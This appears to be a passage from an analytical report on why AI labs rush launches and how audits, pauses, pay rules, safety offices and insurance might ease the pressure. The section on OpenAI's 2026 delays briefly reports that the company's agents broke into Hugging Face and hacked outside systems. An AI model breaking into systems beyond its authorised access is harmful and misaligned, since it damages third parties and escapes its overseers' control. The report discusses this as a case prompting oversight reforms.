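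A lab can't build a frontier model in a week, so to respond quickly to a rival it has to use one that is nearly finished. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) says that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, overtook an older Claude model. It reports speculation that American labs keep trained models in reserve for such moments, but no public evidence that they do. If they do, a rival's release could determine when a lab launches a model without shortening its tests, because the model would already have been waiting.

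Companies can also appear to be racing each other when they are only following the same calendar. DeepSeek and Moonshot both released reasoning models on January 20, 2025, and Alibaba released a model on January 29, the first day of the Lunar New Year. Alibaba may have been responding to DeepSeek, but all three may also have wanted to finish before or during the holiday, much as drug regulators rush approvals in December.

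No published study seems to have compared the dates of labs' launches with quarter-ends or funding deadlines. By chance, about 15% of launches should fall in the last two weeks of a quarter. If internal deadlines doubled that share, a researcher would need about 40 launches to have a good chance of noticing, which means pooling several labs or waiting some years. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 allows a sharper test, because OpenAI is still privately owned. If only Anthropic's launches start to cluster before quarter-ends, its new shareholders are a likely reason.

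The time between finishing a model and launching it would be a better measure than the launch date. A lab can release early because it trained efficiently, so only the time left for testing shows whether the final stage was rushed. Labs could publish this interval in every system card, but outsiders now know it for only a few models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The most direct test requires a rival to drop out for a reason that doesn't affect the others, such as a lawsuit or a data center fire. A fall in AI investment would not work, because it would slow every lab at once. The nearest examples so far are too small or too short. Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot company, in March 2024, but none of the leading labs had been racing Inflection in particular. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it ran out of computing capacity.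 This weakened it as a competitor for a time, but Kimi K3 stayed at the top of the rankings until an Anthropic model replaced it.

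## What could reduce pressure that comes from inside

If all the labs agreed to slow down and kept their word, none would have to respond to the others, but each would still have bonuses, launch dates and computing bills. In the invented example with Richardson's equation, such an agreement would cut a lab's pace from 5 to 2. If the agreement set a limit of 1, people inside every lab would still have targets to meet and would look for work the limit didn't cover.

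In the nuclear test ban of 1963, for example, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but could still test underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty after President Kennedy accepted several safeguards, including an active underground testing program and strong weapons laboratories. The United States carried out about 45 tests a year from 1964 to 1970, up from about 26 a year between 1951 and 1963. The Soviets also kept testing, so rivalry explains some of the increase. The treaty was still worth having because it greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but Kennedy had to make concessions to the people whose work it threatened.

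### Three proposals from 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a one-page accord with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and form a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to.

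The accord sets no limit on speed, so it doesn't change how labs respond to rivals. It could change the bargaining inside a lab, because safety staff who lost an argument with the head of research would have another way to reach the board. It doesn't address pay, investors or computing contracts. Labs can also release a model without waiting for the auditor, so the accord doesn't keep launch dates from cutting testing short.

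*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted in early December. By December 31, they must form a monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. They have about four weeks to hire an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

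The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, lab employees' July 2026 petition, is about rivals. It asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development but doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause." They wanted to be able to slow down later, with someone neutral to check that everyone did. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* points out that the letter assumes labs are close to automating their own research.

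The letter doesn't address incentives inside a lab. But if governments built the tools, executives could no longer say they can't slow down because competitors won't, and they would have to defend a launch date on its own merits.

Dario Amodei's proposals cover more of what labs do internally. In September, he promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. In November, he proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds AI, and pacing the frontier. The law might make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

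The compulsory wait for much stronger models would do the most to reduce pressure from launch dates. If the wait starts when the model is finished, delays in training can't shorten it. It would also cover internal use, which outsiders rarely see. But if a lab could sell the new model during the wait, its product managers could keep their launch date, and evaluators might have 60 days to study internal use but only a week to study public release. The rule would also need to define "much stronger" carefully, because a lab could avoid the wait by making the same progress in several smaller steps.

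Amodei took the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where it has a mixed record. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared American banks of similar size that received different amounts of attention from Federal Reserve supervisors. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans, without growing more slowly or earning less. But Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it failed in March 2023. The supervisors had noticed many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them. An evaluator inside a lab could similarly report that testing was too short and see the launch go ahead, unless someone had the power to stop it. Amodei's plan would give that power to the government.

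### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry shaping the rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller competitors or the public. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had been received coldly outside Anthropic.

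The charge is reasonable because audits and evaluators cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one. If they cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a startup with $100 million in sales would spend half. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller companies were already uneasy about rules the government was working out in private with the largest ones.

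Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Not all large labs act as if regulation would protect them. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

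Even if Sacks is right that Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture, the law could still slow AI development. A lab that is safe from newcomers has less to gain from replacing its own products, which economists call the replacement effect. Customers might pay higher prices as a result, so the slowdown would be a poor reason to pass the law.

Federal legislation has mostly stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist.

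### Changing how labs pay people

A lab can change its own incentives without a law or its rivals' consent. It could make employees keep their shares for longer, so that they still own them when a failure comes to light. Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal (2017) studied shareholder votes on tying executives' pay to long-term results. They compared companies where these proposals narrowly passed with those where they narrowly failed. The companies that adopted the proposals went on to become more valuable and invest more in research. The study didn't measure safety, but it suggests that tying pay to long-term results need not harm a business.

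Labs have been loosening their vesting rules because they compete for staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its rule that new employees wait six months before any of their shares vest. A lab that made recruits wait five years would probably lose many of them to other labs. An agreement among labs could help, though an agreement on pay might break competition law.

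Whether safety bonuses make a lab safer depends on what the lab measures. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The company still paid its executives part of their safety bonus for 2010 and called it the best year for safety in its history. It had done well by its usual measures, which counted incidents and estimated how serious they might have been. A lab that paid bonuses for few reported incidents would reward its staff for not looking for problems.

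Paying people to find faults works better. Chip companies employ large teams of verification engineers to look for faults in a design before manufacturing, because a mistake can be extremely expensive. Intel set aside $475 million to replace faulty Pentium processors in 1994. Using dedicated teams fits the multitask model, in which it helps to separate work that is hard to measure from work that earns a launch bonus. But a count of faults can also become a target, and people would then report many trivial ones.

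### Launching when the tests are finished

In the earlier example, with a fixed launch date and no slack, evaluators got their full four weeks only 30% of the time. If the lab instead launched when the tests were finished, they would always get four weeks, but the launch would be two weeks late on average and at least four weeks late about a quarter of the time.

Without a release date, delays can grow. Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, used to release a new version only when it was ready, and its 2005 version came out almost three years after the previous one. In 2009 it decided to stop adding features on a planned date and then take as long as it needed to fix the remaining bugs. A lab could copy this by setting a firm date for giving evaluators the final model and leaving the launch date open.

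Safety tests can reduce this pressure only if passing them is good evidence that a model is safe. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman describes how OpenAI used an AI model to improve a computer chip's design. A month before a deadline, engineers could either study the model's changes or use the time to get more of them, and they chose to get more. That was sensible because they had already verified that the changes were correct. When the engineers read the changes later, they found that many were improvements they had planned but would never have had time to make. Evaluators have no comparable way to verify that a language model is safe, so a lab under the same time pressure would give up much more by not looking closely.

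### An independent safety office

A safety team needs resources that other departments can't bargain away. A lab could give it a fixed share of all the compute in use each quarter, which would avoid the ambiguity in OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team. The lab could also let the team impose, say, six weeks of delay a year without having to prove a danger, which would help most when a result is unclear.

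After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the accident investigators recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to decide on exceptions to engineering requirements. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set one up, but Michael Griffin, who became administrator in April 2005, soon moved much of the authority's power to the agency's field centers.

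In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might still break off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, since the astronauts could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. One of Griffin's reasons was that the shuttles had to retire in 2010, and a delay would mean more hurry later. Discovery flew safely that July. The reform had brought the disagreement into the open, which hadn't happened before the Columbia accident, but safety staff still couldn't block a launch. NASA was also still working to a fixed date, because the 2010 retirement had replaced its earlier deadline.

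In early 2009, NASA's managers were more cautious. A valve in the shuttle's fuel system had broken on an earlier flight, and engineers couldn't rule out that a fragment would cause serious damage next time. Managers postponed Discovery's launch several times, for a total of about a month. This is better evidence for the reforms because managers waited even though the danger was uncertain, but it's hard to tell how much of their caution came from the new office and how much from remembering the seven astronauts who had died.

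An office that can veto a launch but gains nothing from one may become too cautious, and colleagues may start hiding things from it. A lab could reduce this problem by letting the chief executive overrule the veto, but only in writing and with a copy to the board.

### Money without a release date

An investor who wants to avoid rewarding haste can pay on fixed dates, whatever the lab has released. This removes the release deadline, but it also removes a check on weak projects, since the cancer drug companies with the most cash were the most likely to continue with weak drugs. The investor could instead pay once outside evaluators have finished their work, whatever they find, so the lab would gain nothing by pressing them for a good result.

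Some lenders already attach conditions of this kind. In 2024, the Italian energy company Enel had to pay an extra quarter of a percentage point of interest on several bonds after missing an emissions target. The same penalty on $10 billion of a lab's debt would cost the lab $25 million a year. At that rate, it would take more than five years to reach the $140 million that a two-week delay cost in the earlier example, so a lender would need a much larger penalty to change a lab's decision.

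Labs can also avoid creating new financial deadlines. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sam Altman would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". The delay let OpenAI avoid, for now, the share-sale dates that come with a listing. But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and a funding round also gives a company reasons to impress investors by a certain date.

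### Why stopping is hard for willing leaders

Changing incentives may not be enough, even if a lab's leaders want to stop. Several labs plan to use each generation of models to help make the next one safe. That plan depends on judging well, before each step, whether the next model is safe to run. If the lab can't halt the project for as long as necessary when the answer is no, it is in effect planning to continue regardless of the answer.

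Before a lab can pause, someone has to notice that it should. The signs may be subtle, and the people best placed to see them have spent months on the work they would have to abandon. The manager then has to decide what a large staff will do during the pause. Telling them to do nothing is demoralizing, and if they choose their own projects, some will probably keep making the model more capable. Finding useful work for them takes attention that the manager needs for the danger itself. People will also worry about their jobs, and researchers who disagree with the pause can take their knowledge to another lab.

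The worry about jobs is realistic. Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors, stopped its whole fleet in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and California suspended its permit. It laid off about a quarter of its employees that December, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a year later. General Motors gave growing competition as one reason, so Cruise might have survived the pause if it had had no competitors.

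A lab can prepare for some of these problems by deciding in advance who would work on what during a pause and guaranteeing their pay. It could also practice with short pauses when nothing is wrong, so that a real one would feel less like an emergency. A lab could also withdraw one risky ability and keep the rest of the model running, just as self-driving companies often limit a service to certain districts or kinds of weather.

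People disagree about how much a lab can reduce this pressure by itself. Some want to give every employee the right to stop dangerous work, but workers on the Deepwater Horizon had that right, and it didn't prevent the explosion. Others doubt that an organization can have more than one top priority. In their view, a lab that ranks caution second to shipping will give up caution whenever the two conflict, but a lab that put caution first might never raise enough money to build a frontier model.

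Another objection is that companies become careful only when regulators make them, and that banks and drug makers have strong risk departments because the law requires it. There is much truth in this, but rules don't automatically make people careful. Staff who think a safety rule is pointless tend to work around it, and may then do the same with important ones. Outside rules probably work best when the people who follow them understand the danger.

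Changing an organization's habits also takes time. Genesis Health System, a hospital group in Iowa, reported a large fall in serious accidents after a campaign of about eight years. In late 2026, OpenAI was less than 18 months from its target date for an automated AI researcher. Hospitals also had an advantage over AI labs, because everyone can see when a patient has been harmed.

### Delays that OpenAI chose in 2026

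OpenAI slowed itself at least three times in 2026, each time in response to a specific danger. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model involved, according to a company statement that Nolan quotes. Axios reports that OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier-model development. The company's statement covers only that model, which OpenAI had never planned to release.

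In August, OpenAI delayed Astra over possible misuse by hackers, but released it only weeks later, in early September. On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of another new model over safety concerns. The next day, Altman told CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", as Rugaber and colleagues report.

September 29 was also the date of OpenAI's annual developer event. The company held the event on time and presented other products, whether or not executives had hoped to show the halted model there. This suggests that a lab can hold a public event on schedule without committing to show a particular model, which makes the model easier to hold back.

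OpenAI also moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems. Brockman told Stratechery that this was a cultural and operational change, and that every company should treat the threat as an emergency. When the interviewer asked why OpenAI hadn't done it before the break-in, Brockman answered that earlier models would have found fewer weaknesses, and that some of the company's best engineers had built a more secure test environment early in the year.

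The timing still counts against the company. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, an incident prompted a response that the warnings had not. A lab can't rely on learning from incidents when the first one might do irreversible harm.

The government caused other delays that year. It suspended two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks under export controls, and made OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The suspension may partly explain why Anthropic grew more slowly in the third quarter, but its revenue still rose by almost half, so losing its newest models for weeks didn't ruin the company.

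### Employees and whistleblowers

Employees can put pressure on a lab in ways that its rivals and investors don't. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. The protest led Google not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the work with other suppliers.

The strongest statements in 2026 came from senior people. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly supported the warning about extinction. He added that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

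Employees don't always want caution. When they forced OpenAI's board to take Altman back in November 2023, many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal had put that deal in doubt. They may well have supported him anyway, but the shares gave them a reason to want the company to carry on as before.

Legal protection matters more to employees who have something to lose. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined large corporate frauds in the United States and found that employees had exposed about 17% of them. Most of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed. Employees were much more likely to come forward in health care, where a law lets whistleblowers keep part of the money the government recovers.

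Rushing a safety evaluation is usually legal, so an evaluator who gets one week instead of four may have no violation to report. California's 2025 law helps by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and by protecting employees who assess the most serious risks. If a lab's framework promised four weeks of testing, a whistleblower could report a cut to one week, though labs might respond by promising less in their frameworks.

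### Insurance and boards

Compulsory insurance could make the cost of haste visible before anything went wrong. In the earlier example, no department gained when two more weeks of testing cut the chance of a $20 billion failure from 2% to 1%. But suppose an insurer covered the whole loss and charged its average cost:

| | Launch now | Test for two more weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance premium | $400 million | $200 million |
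| Lost revenue | None | $140 million |
| Total cost | $400 million | $340 million |

If the lab charged the premium to its product department, the managers who wanted to launch would save $60 million by waiting. Insurance would then solve the bargaining problem without a veto or a change in anyone's values.

Using insurance to reduce a lab's internal pressure to race depends on insurers being able to tell a 2% risk of catastrophe from a 1% risk, even though no lab has ever caused one. It also needs someone able to pay, and Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might not cover a catastrophe. American law makes all nuclear operators contribute if one has an accident too big for its own insurance. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A similar cost-sharing rule for AI labs would give each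 lab a reason to care about its rivals' testing. But the nuclear law also limits what operators must pay in total, which weakens their incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

Boards can act without knowing the exact risk. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lose nothing personally if revenue falls or the company misses a sales target. They don't choose launch dates, but they can appoint directors who would stop a reckless launch if they heard about the problem in time. The founders and employees, acting together, can also overrule the trust.

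The board committees in the White House accord will have the same need for information. At the pace of the launches David Robinson worked on at OpenAI, a committee that met quarterly would see roughly one launch per meeting. It would often see that launch only after the model was in use, unless the company had to tell it each planned date in advance.
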